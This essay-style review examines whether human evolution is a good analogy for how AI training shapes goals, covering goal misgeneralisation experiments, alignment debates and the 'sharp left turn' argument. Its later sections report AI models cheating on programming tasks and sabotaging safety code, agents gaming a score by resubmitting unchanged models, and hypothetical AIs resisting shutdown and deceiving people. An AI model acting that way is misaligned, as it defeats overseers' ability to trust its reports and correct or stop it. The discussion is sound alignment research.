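Premise 3 depends on how training works, and even the argument's best-known defenders, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, accept that training differs from evolution. They note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that AI systems learn from human text and artificial problems, not from life in a band of hunter-gatherers. Premises 1 and 2 concern biology and psychology, so we can test them without knowing anything about AI.

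Inclusive genetic fitness measures an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on relatives who share them. Biologists need this wider measure because some organisms, such as worker ants, help their relatives but have no offspring. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) gives such species as an example of what natural selection seems at first unable to explain. In humans, a sister's child counts half as much as one's own. If a woman has one fewer child because she helps her sister raise three more, her inclusive fitness rises by 3 × ½ − 1, or half a child.

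### How the argument developed

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why evolution gave humans any motive except inclusive genetic fitness. People can work out how their behaviour affects reproduction, so in principle they could pursue fitness directly. He answered that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Our ancestors instead inherited many separate desires, each of which had usually led to more descendants.

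*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made this part of a general account of outer and inner processes. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most organisms, such as plants, respond in ways that selection has already shaped. Human brains search and plan, so people can do things that are new in evolutionary history, such as building computers. People choose these things by their own standards, and the results may do little for their fitness. Hubinger and colleagues suggest the decision not to have children as an example. They call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof,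 but rest their case about AI on other arguments.

Yudkowsky gave the comparison much more weight in his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, published an edited version as *AGI Ruin*. Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, he wrote, and "it is what happened in the only case we know about". He also argued that the same result should be expected again, because experience tends to correct false beliefs when their predictions fail, but there is no similar correction for a goal that produces the right behaviour during training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

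Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' summary, a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution as a cautionary tale. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained the argument using food. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people wanted and what was good for them into a large one.

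Hubinger and colleagues warned that an AI's goals might differ from its training target, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to differ, with fatal results. An AI that pursues "something other than its training target" could have slightly odd priorities, or it could kill everybody. The human case could be good evidence for the milder outcome but poor evidence for the fatal one.

### Sober's sorting toy

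The word "for" in premise 1 is ambiguous. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained why in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube of balls, divided by shelves with holes in them, with smaller holes in the lower shelves. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so the balls that end up there are all green.

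Sober would say that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. "Selection of" refers to the things that get through, and "selection for" refers to the property that got them through. The small balls are green, but they would still fall to the bottom if someone painted them red.

The taste for sugar fits this pattern. Our ancestors benefited from the energy in ripe fruit and honey, and sweetness was a sign of that energy, as green is a sign of smallness in the toy example. People who enjoyed sweet things got more energy, so the enjoyment spread. A calorie-free sweetener is like a large ball painted green. People still enjoy its sweetness, but it lacks the energy that made the enjoyment useful.

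In Sober's terms, premise 1 is misleading. If fitness is a count of descendants, it can't have caused some of our ancestors to have more of them. The causes were traits such as resistance to disease and affection for infants. Premise 1 still works as a summary, because traits that spread by natural selection did so by helping their carriers or their carriers' relatives to leave more descendants. But it leaves out what our ancestors wanted. Before contraception, a man who wanted sex and a man who wanted descendants might have had equally large families, in which case selection could not have favoured one motive over the other.

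Selection also could not favour a motive that nobody had, because it requires variation, the first of Lewontin's principles. If Yudkowsky is right about the history, no early human wanted to spread genes, because none had the concept. That gives a simple explanation of why people don't value fitness as such. It also suggests a limit to the comparison with AI, because a language model may read about its developers' aims during training.

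### Whether evolution can have a goal

Biologists often describe living things as if they had goals. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when this is justified. He distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among variants.

Okasha thinks it can be reasonable to treat an organism as an agent if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. For example, a bird's wings, eyes and alarm calls all help it to survive and reproduce. This description doesn't fit when parts of an organism work against each other, as in a fungus Lewontin described, where a particle that multiplies quickly inside the cell can kill the whole fungus.

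He finds much less justification for treating natural selection as an agent. An agent chooses whatever best serves its goal, so if selection were an agent, it would reliably increase something. But selection can lower even the average fitness of the population, which is the obvious candidate. In a textbook example, a shrub evolves a trunk and shades its neighbours. The made-up numbers below give the surviving offspring of each plant.

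| | Among shrubs | Among trees |
|---|---|---|
| Shrub | 2 | 1 |
| Tree | 3 | 1.5 |

A tree always leaves one and a half times as many offspring as a shrub in the same place, so trees spread just as the dark aphids did. But once only trees are left, each plant has 1.5 offspring, down from 2 when all the plants were shrubs, because trees use energy to grow trunks that no longer give them an advantage. If evolution aimed for more offspring, the shrubs would have remained.

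Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, accepts that "evolution is not really the sort of entity that can want". He finds no comfort in this, because an AI might likewise decide that humans are too incoherent to have clear goals, and it might not care about those goals anyway.

Developers have intentions for an AI, even if they express them badly, so there is often a fact about whether it does what they meant. Nobody intended anything for humans, but we can restate the argument without giving evolution a goal by comparing the effects that made some genes more common with what people now want. This comparison gives no single standard for how far humans have fallen short.

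### Sotala on what fitness measures

The writer Kaj Sotala has argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths: 36 with two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 with one light and one dark copy, and 16 with two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the palest moths breed, along with three-quarters of the middle group and half of the darkest.

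That leaves 36, 36 and 8 moths. If each passes on 100 gene copies, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, and the light variant's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. The original moths had 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light variant's fitness is 45 new copies per original copy and the dark variant's is 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitnesses measure how strongly that preference affected breeding, so it would be strange to conclude that the breeder was trying to produce fit moths.

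The arithmetic is the same if birds, rather than a breeder, remove the moths by eating those they can see. In England, factory soot once gave dark moths better camouflage, and pale moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner. Sotala infers that selection has no constant target and favours different traits at different times. In humans, those traits included enjoying sex, wanting children and caring for them. Most people still have these traits, so he thinks human history is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI trained to care about people would go on caring.

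One reply from Sotala's readers was that the causes run in different directions in the two moth stories. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Helping survival and reproduction is therefore what the traits on the changing list have in common. This defends premise 1 as a summary, but a feature common to every case of selection is still not a goal.

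Another reader doubted that selecting for fitness and selecting for particular traits were ever alternatives for evolution, as Sotala describes them. Animals that grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat have a rule that covers both conditions. In principle, an organism with enough such rules would in effect pursue fitness everywhere. No organism has them all, because brains and genes use resources, so selection produces something simpler that works in the conditions at hand. Training an AI on human values might likewise produce something simpler that works in the training conditions.

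This second reply is the more damaging one. Selection acted on whether children survived, and parents' affection was one of the things that kept them alive. We can call this "selection for caring about children" only because we identified the motive afterwards. Similarly, a developer who tries to train an AI to care about people rewards its behaviour, which more than one motive may produce. Sotala's optimism is justified only if training can select the caring motive over the others, and the biology doesn't settle whether it can.

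The disagreement narrowed during the discussion. Sotala accepts that a desire can persist while its consequences change, and that an AI might therefore behave in ways its developers did not intend. But he rejects the claim that human history gives strong reason to expect the AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. Our ancestors would find much of modern life strange, but he thinks they would understand why people compete for respect or try to cure diseases.

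### What people want

Soares tests premise 2 by imagining an offer to kill you now and replace you with a machine, built from your atoms, that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who valued only inclusive fitness should be delighted, but most people would be horrified. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved from flesh to silicon and no longer had genomes. If the parents would still love them, then spreading genes was not what they cared about in loving their children.

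This would surprise few biologists. According to a comment on Soares's essay, researchers before the 1980s often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness, but mostly regarded this as a simplification. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explicitly rejected the idea that animals and people make decisions this way. They proposed that the mind contains many adaptations, each responding to something that correlated with fitness in the past, such as food, mates or kin.

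Sotala thinks contraception, the usual evidence for premise 2, is a poor example, because people limited their families long before modern methods existed. He cites anthropologists who recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Foragers often have fewer children than farmers, because small children are a burden to people on the move, while farmers can expect theirs to work on the farm later. On this view, people weigh children against other things much as they always have, and modern conditions have changed the result. A reader objected that infanticide is a very bad substitute for contraception, since a woman still goes through the strain and danger of pregnancy.

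Sperm banks are a better example, because using them to have children takes a man so little effort. Some donors have fathered hundreds of children, yet very few men try to. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on their book's website, that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas people compete fiercely for places at elite universities. Sotala replies that there were no sperm banks when human desires evolved, so we shouldn't expect a desire to use them. That explains why premise 2 is true. A man who valued fitness itself wouldn't need an instinct for using sperm banks, because he could work out that they would let him have more children.

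### Cannell's count of humans

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, the writer Jacob Cannell (2023) argues for judging evolution by the number of humans instead. His subtitle refers to Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalise while its good behaviour does not. Cannell sets the expected score of a typical great ape species at 1 and puts the human score above 10,000. There are a few hundred thousand chimpanzees in the wild and 8.2 billion humans, which fits that estimate.

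Cannell would say evolution had failed if intelligence had made a species lose interest in reproducing and die out. He thinks that if this were common, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species, and they have found none. He doesn't see people's indirect motives as a problem, because many imperfect desires together kept the species going. If those desires began to fail, he expects that genes that made people want descendants more directly would spread.

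The missing ruins are weak evidence because humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology, which gives us one success and no other attempts to compare it with. Even if intelligence usually prevented such species from arising or lasting, we would still find ourselves in a place where it had not, as Cannell acknowledges.

His readers also disputed the measure. One imagined a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. In a species with limited room to grow, this gene will take over even if it drives the species to extinction, so selection within a species doesn't aim at large numbers. Cannell answered that such a gene could fail in the long run if it spread too well, and that selection at larger scales would favour defences against it. Another commenter objected to measuring success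 by a gene's relative frequency, because a gene could reach 100% by cutting a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it. Neither numbers nor relative frequency behaves like a goal in every case, as we would expect from Okasha's account. One commenter proposed total body mass, by which cattle beat humans because farmers breed them for food.

United Nations figures show that how well humans appear to fit evolution's aims depends greatly on the measure used. The population and birth figures come from *World Population Prospects 2024*. The figures on what people want come from a survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries, published in the UN Population Fund's 2025 report *The Real Fertility Crisis*.

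| Measure | Figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2.5 billion in 1950 and 8.2 billion in 2024, with a peak of about 10.3 billion expected in the 2080s | A great success so far |
| Births per woman | 3.3 in 1990 and about 2.3 in 2024, with more than half of all countries below 2.1 | Growth is ending as people gain more control over reproduction |
| What people say they want | Most commonly two children, though 39% say that money has limited or will limit their family | People value children, but not as many as possible |

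Population size supports Cannell, but it reflects past births and falling death rates as well as present choices. Births per woman is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Where few children die, about 2.1 births per woman keep a population stable. If a country stays at 1.4, each generation is about a third smaller than the one before, apart from migration. According to the survey, though, not every missing birth should be treated as a change in values, since some people want more children than they can afford. People's answers about their ideal family size are the most direct evidence on premise 2, because someone who valued only fitness would not stop at two children when a third was affordable.

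Cannell could reply that low fertility will correct itself. If a strong wish for children is partly genetic, people who have it will leave more descendants, and the wish will spread. But that takes many generations, and culture can change family size within one. Neither Cannell nor Yudkowsky and Soares can count a future recovery or collapse as evidence of whether evolution has succeeded.

Each measure also corresponds to a different worry about AI. Cannell's count corresponds to the worry that humanity won't survive advanced AI. Falling birth rates correspond to the worry that a system that did well in training will do worse when it has new options. What people say they want corresponds to the worry that the system doesn't value its target in the first place. An AI could pass Cannell's test and still fail the other two.

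### The weaker claim

Sotala and Soares can both accept that selecting on outcomes can produce minds that do not value the selected outcome in itself. This holds even if evolution has no goal, as long as genes spread because of their effects and the people this process produced care about food, friends and children for their own sake. One species is enough to show that this can happen, which is all Hubinger and colleagues needed to call the comparison partly an existence proof.

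The original argument's conclusion that a trained AI *will* pursue something else needs much more support. In the discussion of Cannell's essay, one reader argued that rewarding a learner for some result doesn't guarantee that it will want that result, but doesn't rule it out either, since somebody probably does want to maximise their inclusive fitness. The reader treated the likelihood of catastrophic failure as a separate question, and declined to give a general probability without knowing how the learner works.

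The same reader doubted that a near match between the goal and the target is always good enough. Cannell's example was an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, which is about as close to valuing fitness as anyone could then come. For most of history, what was good for a man's children was usually good for his genes. But if the Sumerian's descendants could one day copy their minds into computers, his wish might come true without any of his genes surviving. Soares expects such gaps to widen as a mind gains power over the world, because two goals that agree in ordinary conditions can favour very different outcomes when pursued to the extreme. Whether that happens with AI depends on which motives training produces and what the finished system can do, and we can't learn either from the history of human desire.

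## Whether training gives AI unintended goals as evolution did humans

The gap between human desires and genetic fitness is relevant to AI only if training shapes a model roughly as natural selection shaped people. That was the third premise of the argument from human desires, and many critics dispute it. Some think training is more like a person's upbringing than the evolution of the species.

### Two ways to line up the levels

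Natural selection shaped human values indirectly, by changing the genes that specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A lifetime of experience then formed each person's knowledge, habits and values. AI training might therefore correspond to evolution or to learning within a lifetime.

| In humans | In AI, if training resembles evolution | In AI, if training resembles a lifetime of learning |
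|---|---|---|
| Natural selection changes genes | Gradient descent changes parameters | Engineers revise the training code and the reward |
| Genes specify learning rules and reward circuits | Parameters specify how the network responds and learns in use | The code specifies the learning rule and the reward |
| A lifetime of learning forms knowledge and values | The network picks things up during a task | Gradient descent forms knowledge and values in the parameters |

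The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended the right-hand column in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, whereas the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome described those connections, it would have less than one bit for every 12,500 of them. Not every connection stores separate information, but Byrnes thinks that almost everything an adult knows must still come from learning. In a neural network, gradient descent sets the parameters that hold the knowledge.

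Buckman takes the opposite view in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, comparing training to evolution rather than to human learning. Buckman's reasons are that a network has separate phases of training and use, while people learn all the time, and that making a broadly capable model takes an internet's worth of text.

Both sides have found real similarities. The tests for a good analogy depend on causes rather than the number of similarities, so we should ask what caused the gap between fitness and human desires, and whether the same causes operate in training.

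| Cause of the gap in humans | Does it operate in training? |
|---|---|
| Genes affect values only through learning rules and reward circuits | No, because gradient descent changes the parameters that produce behaviour |
| No early human had the concept of fitness | Mostly not, because language models read about honesty, helpfulness and what developers want |
| Selection gave little feedback, in effect a count of descendants | Not in pretraining, which scores every token, but a long task in reinforcement learning may earn a single score |
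| The world changed after the desires evolved | Yes, because people use models in situations that training did not include |

The evolutionary comparison is therefore weakest for a model that has only been pretrained. It gets stronger as developers rely more on reinforcement learning with occasional rewards.

### What a person's own learning predicts

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that once we know a person's learning rules, reward circuits and surroundings, we learn nothing more about their values from the evolutionary history behind them. AI likewise has a learning process, a reward and a training environment. We can watch values form in billions of people, including children growing up now, whereas human evolution happened once and nobody knows exactly which pressures mattered. Pope gave roughly 60 per cent of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4 per cent to evolution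 and 36 per cent to everything else, including experiments on neural networks. He later moved much of the weight to those experiments.

Pope argues that people's values usually have a lot in common with what they found rewarding earlier in life, even though people don't simply pursue reward itself. Most people wouldn't press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed someone in their family, so they too depart from the criterion that shaped them. But someone who grew up loving dogs doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that great power would change this. If the same holds for AI, its goals will be recognisably related to what training rewarded and will stay fairly stable as its abilities grow. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much stranger goals.

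Billions of people provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all have similar learning rules and reward circuits. They show how values vary with upbringing, but provide little evidence about a learner with very different rewards. Children come to love dogs and people partly because affection is rewarding to them from the start, whereas a model that earns reward when its code passes tests has no such inborn reaction. Pope's comparison also doesn't help us predict which of several rewarded things a learner will come to value. If working code and passed tests always went together in training, the model could end up pursuing either.

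### Who designs the learner

Byrnes's essay is mainly about how people will build AGI. He defines the evolutionary comparison by three claims, and expects at most two of them to hold:

- An automated outer process searches for an inner one.
- The outer process does most of the design work, so programmers don't understand how the result works.
- The inner process is intelligent by itself, as a person can answer a question without waiting for natural selection to act on their descendants.

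Byrnes observes that engineers learned to build flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding the machines, and that people also invented the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks automated search suits programs that take little computation to run but are extremely complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but take a great deal of computation to run. If each candidate needed a year to show how well it learned, a search would get only a few dozen results in a programmer's career. Programmers would do better to study each failure and work out a fix, as Turing expected his experimenter to do. Byrnes adds that an algorithm found by blind search might run many times more slowly, because it would imitate operations that a chip can perform directly.

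Byrnes conceded that the evolutionary comparison could hold in one case, if training produced a network that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can keep extending it by itself, in ways its programmers don't understand. He thought this unlikely because the more a network already knows, the less training pushes it to learn during a task, and because GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, could take in only a limited amount of text at once.

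Today's agents are closer to that case. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents spend up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain other models. The agents started each attempt afresh but read a file of notes on what they had already tried, and their best results kept improving. This makes Byrnes's expectation less secure but doesn't refute it, because he had something more open-ended in mind than a file of notes.

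Unintended goals are still a concern even if Byrnes's argument is right. He did not know which route would make safe AI easier, and he expected serious difficulties on both. When engineers write a reward for one environment, the system can behave in ways they did not expect when it enters another.

### How genes steer a brain

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks AI developers can learn from how genes steer brains. Genes can't react to a passing predator, but they affect what animals' brains treat as rewarding, which leads most animals to behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce.

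Miller's example is a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Each simulated creature had one network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation. Genes fixed the rating network, and the creature learned from its ratings. The environment contained food, obstacles and predators, but supplied no rewards. If the genes set the rating network badly, the creature learned to harm itself, for instance by running towards predators.

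Miller thinks a single measure of fitness would guide animals worse than their many separate drives do. Its signals would often come too late, since many animals die before their offspring grow up. Rivals or the animal itself could also exploit it. He infers that developers should break the problem of AI's goals into parts. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in a different setting. When their agents improved a model's score on only one test of a fault, the improvement did not generalise.

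Miller also urges caution, because the well-adapted brains we see today are the survivors of an enormous number of failures. One of his readers replied that natural selection solves every problem by trial and error on this scale, including problems an engineer would find easy. The reader is right that we can't judge how hard the problem is for people by the number of failures.

### What training on behaviour leaves open

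Defenders of the evolutionary comparison can accept that gradient descent changes parameters directly. But it changes them according to the network's outputs, so developers don't choose the mechanism that produces those outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on their book's website, that engineers who demand a new ability get a mostly working solution that a simple optimiser found by trial and error.

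*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one when conditions change. An environment is ambiguous in this sense if an agent would behave the same way there whichever goal it pursued, even though the goals call for different behaviour elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen, which depends on which goal the network learns more easily and on whether the developers notice the ambiguity and add examples that remove it.

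*The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue in which a pessimist and an optimist debate the comparison with human evolution. The pessimist, like Yudkowsky, relies on human evolution as the only known case, and says today's models seem well behaved because developers trained them to seem so. The optimist answers that developers can give far more detailed feedback than natural selection did, and that even selective breeding has produced loyal dogs.

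Breeding can also produce unintended traits. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced hens that bullied their neighbours. The optimist thinks a breeder could have foreseen these results by considering the easiest way for the animals to meet each criterion.

The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also prefers breeding to evolution as an analogy for training. Breeding is closer to training in one important way, because someone chooses the selection criterion and can change it after a bad result. But breeders also judge animals by their appearance and behaviour, so the analogy doesn't remove the ambiguity about goals.

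The defenders' other reply is that humans still show the failure is possible, which gives developers a reason to look for it in AI. To support a claim that the failure is likely, the comparison must also predict other things correctly. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* asks for successful predictions about deep learning. One suggestion was that evolution and training can both get stuck unless mutations or training steps become larger. The sceptic replied that this seems to favour learning rates that rise and fall, but that, as far as they knew, these do no better than rates that only fall.

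### Goals that formed in game-playing agents

Researchers can also train AI systems and see what goals form, without relying on a comparison with evolution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two problems. In goal misspecification, developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the system generalises wrongly from its training, even if the reward was right.

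*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second problem. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end.

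Another agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Then, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

These results fit both stories. The keys resemble sugar in the evolutionary story, but also the things a child learns to like because they usually come before a reward. Langosco and colleagues mention the human taste for food and love as a parallel. They add that their experiments don't show the kind of agent Hubinger and colleagues describe, which searches through plans by a standard of its own. What the CoinRun agent learned may not be coherent enough to call a goal. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through in all 114 cases where it reached it, even though the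 part of the system that estimated future reward gave the highest value to standing beside the wall.

Moving the coin to a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. Natural selection could not add such examples on purpose, as these researchers did. However, the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate, and the developers of a large model may not.

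### How earlier training affects later goals

Developers train large models in stages, and a goal from one stage could survive into the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, for 108 agents in all. They ran each agent 100 times in each of 276 kinds of two-object maze and recorded which object it reached first.

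Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. In 89.73 per cent of the pairs that the researchers had held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Features of the first goal kept their value to the agents after the second stage of training. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

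Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired by theories of how animals learn associations. Each feature has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1, every value starts at zero and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Feature | After training on red crosses | After further training on red diamonds |
|---|---|---|
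| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.25 |

The red diamond is now worth 1, but the red cross is worth 1.25, so the agent would prefer its old goal to its latest one. If the second goal had been a black diamond, the value of "diamond" would have reached 0.5, because "black" would have started from zero.

The full model allows for some features being easier to learn than others. It has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, they could predict the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

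These findings fit lifetime learning better than evolution. The model comes from research on how animals learn during their lives, and the agents' goals followed from what training had rewarded. But small networks in mazes can't show which features will matter in a language model. Even among maze agents, the feature they rely on varies. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than colour, whereas one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

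In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks did not reward, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour.

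The evolutionary story is compatible with an unexpected result like this, but does not explain why permission made a difference. Human learning is a closer parallel, since someone who gets away with cheating may come to see themselves as dishonest, but bluffing in a card game does not have this effect. The parallel probably holds because the model learned from human writing, in which cheating and other bad conduct often go together. Neither comparison was needed to discover this feature of the training text.

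### Whether developers can correct a model

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and exploiting a flawed measure of success. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and retrained much smaller models. For each fault, five agents working in parallel proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

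An agent's score combined three to five tests of the fault. For each test, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one was closed by the new method. If a model rose from 40 to 70 per cent, the method had closed half the gap. They multiplied these figures, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

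For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods the agents chose for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and generally reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. The best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, which covered seven of the faults. That comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after a trial, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

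In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent for good behaviour in the simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The early version had received some training on good behaviour before the agent began.

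Neither the evolutionary story nor the lifetime-learning story predicts these numbers. Selective breeding is the closest comparison, because the researchers chose the traits, measured them and kept what worked. The results are evidence against the view that developers have no useful control over a model's behaviour. They don't refute the pessimist in the dialogue, because every test measured behaviour, and a model that had learned to behave well only in such tests could pass. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against this in the Opus trial by rejecting methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test.

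The agents sometimes pursued the score at the expense of the task. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might give it a higher score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but the researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to escape detection could do more damage.

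*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if no agent cheats, automated safety research may look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, so developers could wrongly believe a system is safe. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing faults that existing tests can measure. Their method can't yet help with faults that nobody has a test for.

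They also did not check whether their corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Brown and Young's mazes give some reason to think that earlier training can have a lasting effect, but an unwanted goal could persist in the same way. To find out whether corrections last, developers could correct a model, train it further on long tasks and repeat the tests.

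## Whether human history predicts a sudden jump in AI ability

Developers need time to test whether a correction lasts, and they may have little of it if an AI's abilities suddenly jump. People who expect such a jump often point to the rise of humans. Their argument has five steps.

1. In the few million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, natural selection changed their brains only modestly. Human brains are about three times as large but have the same main parts.
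2. Humans then went from stone tools to spacecraft in an instant of evolutionary time.
3. So a modest change to a mind can lead to an explosion in what it can do.
4. Training also changes a network by modest steps.
5. So an AI's abilities may explode at some point during training.

If we shrank the 3.8 billion years since life began to a training run of 100 days, the 12,000 years since the first farms would take up the last 27 seconds. A developer who tested the model once a day would see nothing unusual until those 27 seconds had passed. But this assumes that training time corresponds to evolutionary time, which critics dispute.

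### Soares's sharp left turn

Soares gave the argument its best-known form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually train an AI that copes very well with situations unlike those in its training. He thinks it will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and threaten the whole world almost on its own. It will achieve its most impressive feats without being trained for them, just as humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets. He calls this stage the sharp left turn. The AI need not redesign itself, he argues, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

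Soares also predicts that the AI's good behaviour will not keep up with its abilities. As a precedent, he points out that people did not adopt genetic fitness as their goal once they could reason about it.

He argues that training pushes a system more strongly towards general ability than towards the goals its developers want. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because they all depend on the same logic and the same physical world. But accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so these lessons do not favour the developers' goals. A capable system can also work out that it will not achieve its goal if somebody shuts it down, which undermines whatever training taught it about accepting shutdown.

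Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games. The systems learn to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to convince themselves that bad situations are unlikely. After the sharp left turn, they still avoid wishful thinking, because it would be a handicap anywhere, but they no longer accept being shut down and may deceive people to prevent it.

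The two predictions are separate, because an AI's abilities could jump while its goals stayed acceptable, or its behaviour could get worse as its abilities grew gradually. One of Soares's readers asked why skill in science and determination in pursuing goals should arrive together. Matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, yet the Industrial Revolution gave people huge amounts of energy without letting them create useful amounts of matter. Similarly, an AI might become better than people at science long before it began to resist shutdown.

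It is hard to say what would refute Soares's prediction of a sharp left turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, but he can't specify the thresholds in advance. He does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, because he expects such answers before the turn.

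### Pope's explanation of the human jump

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) accepts that human abilities exploded but attributes this to a peculiarity of animal evolution that AI training doesn't share.

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, and this learning is much faster than the change in their species' genes.
2. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. The next generation inherits only genes, which natural selection has altered slightly.
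3. Humans began to pass on part of what they learned through teaching, imitation and language, so that knowledge could build up.
4. The jump therefore came from keeping what earlier generations had lost, and required no sudden improvement in the brain.
5. AI developers don't train billions of short-lived learners and then delete them. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and keep the result.
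6. So AI training has no comparable waste to remove, and the human jump is no reason to expect another.

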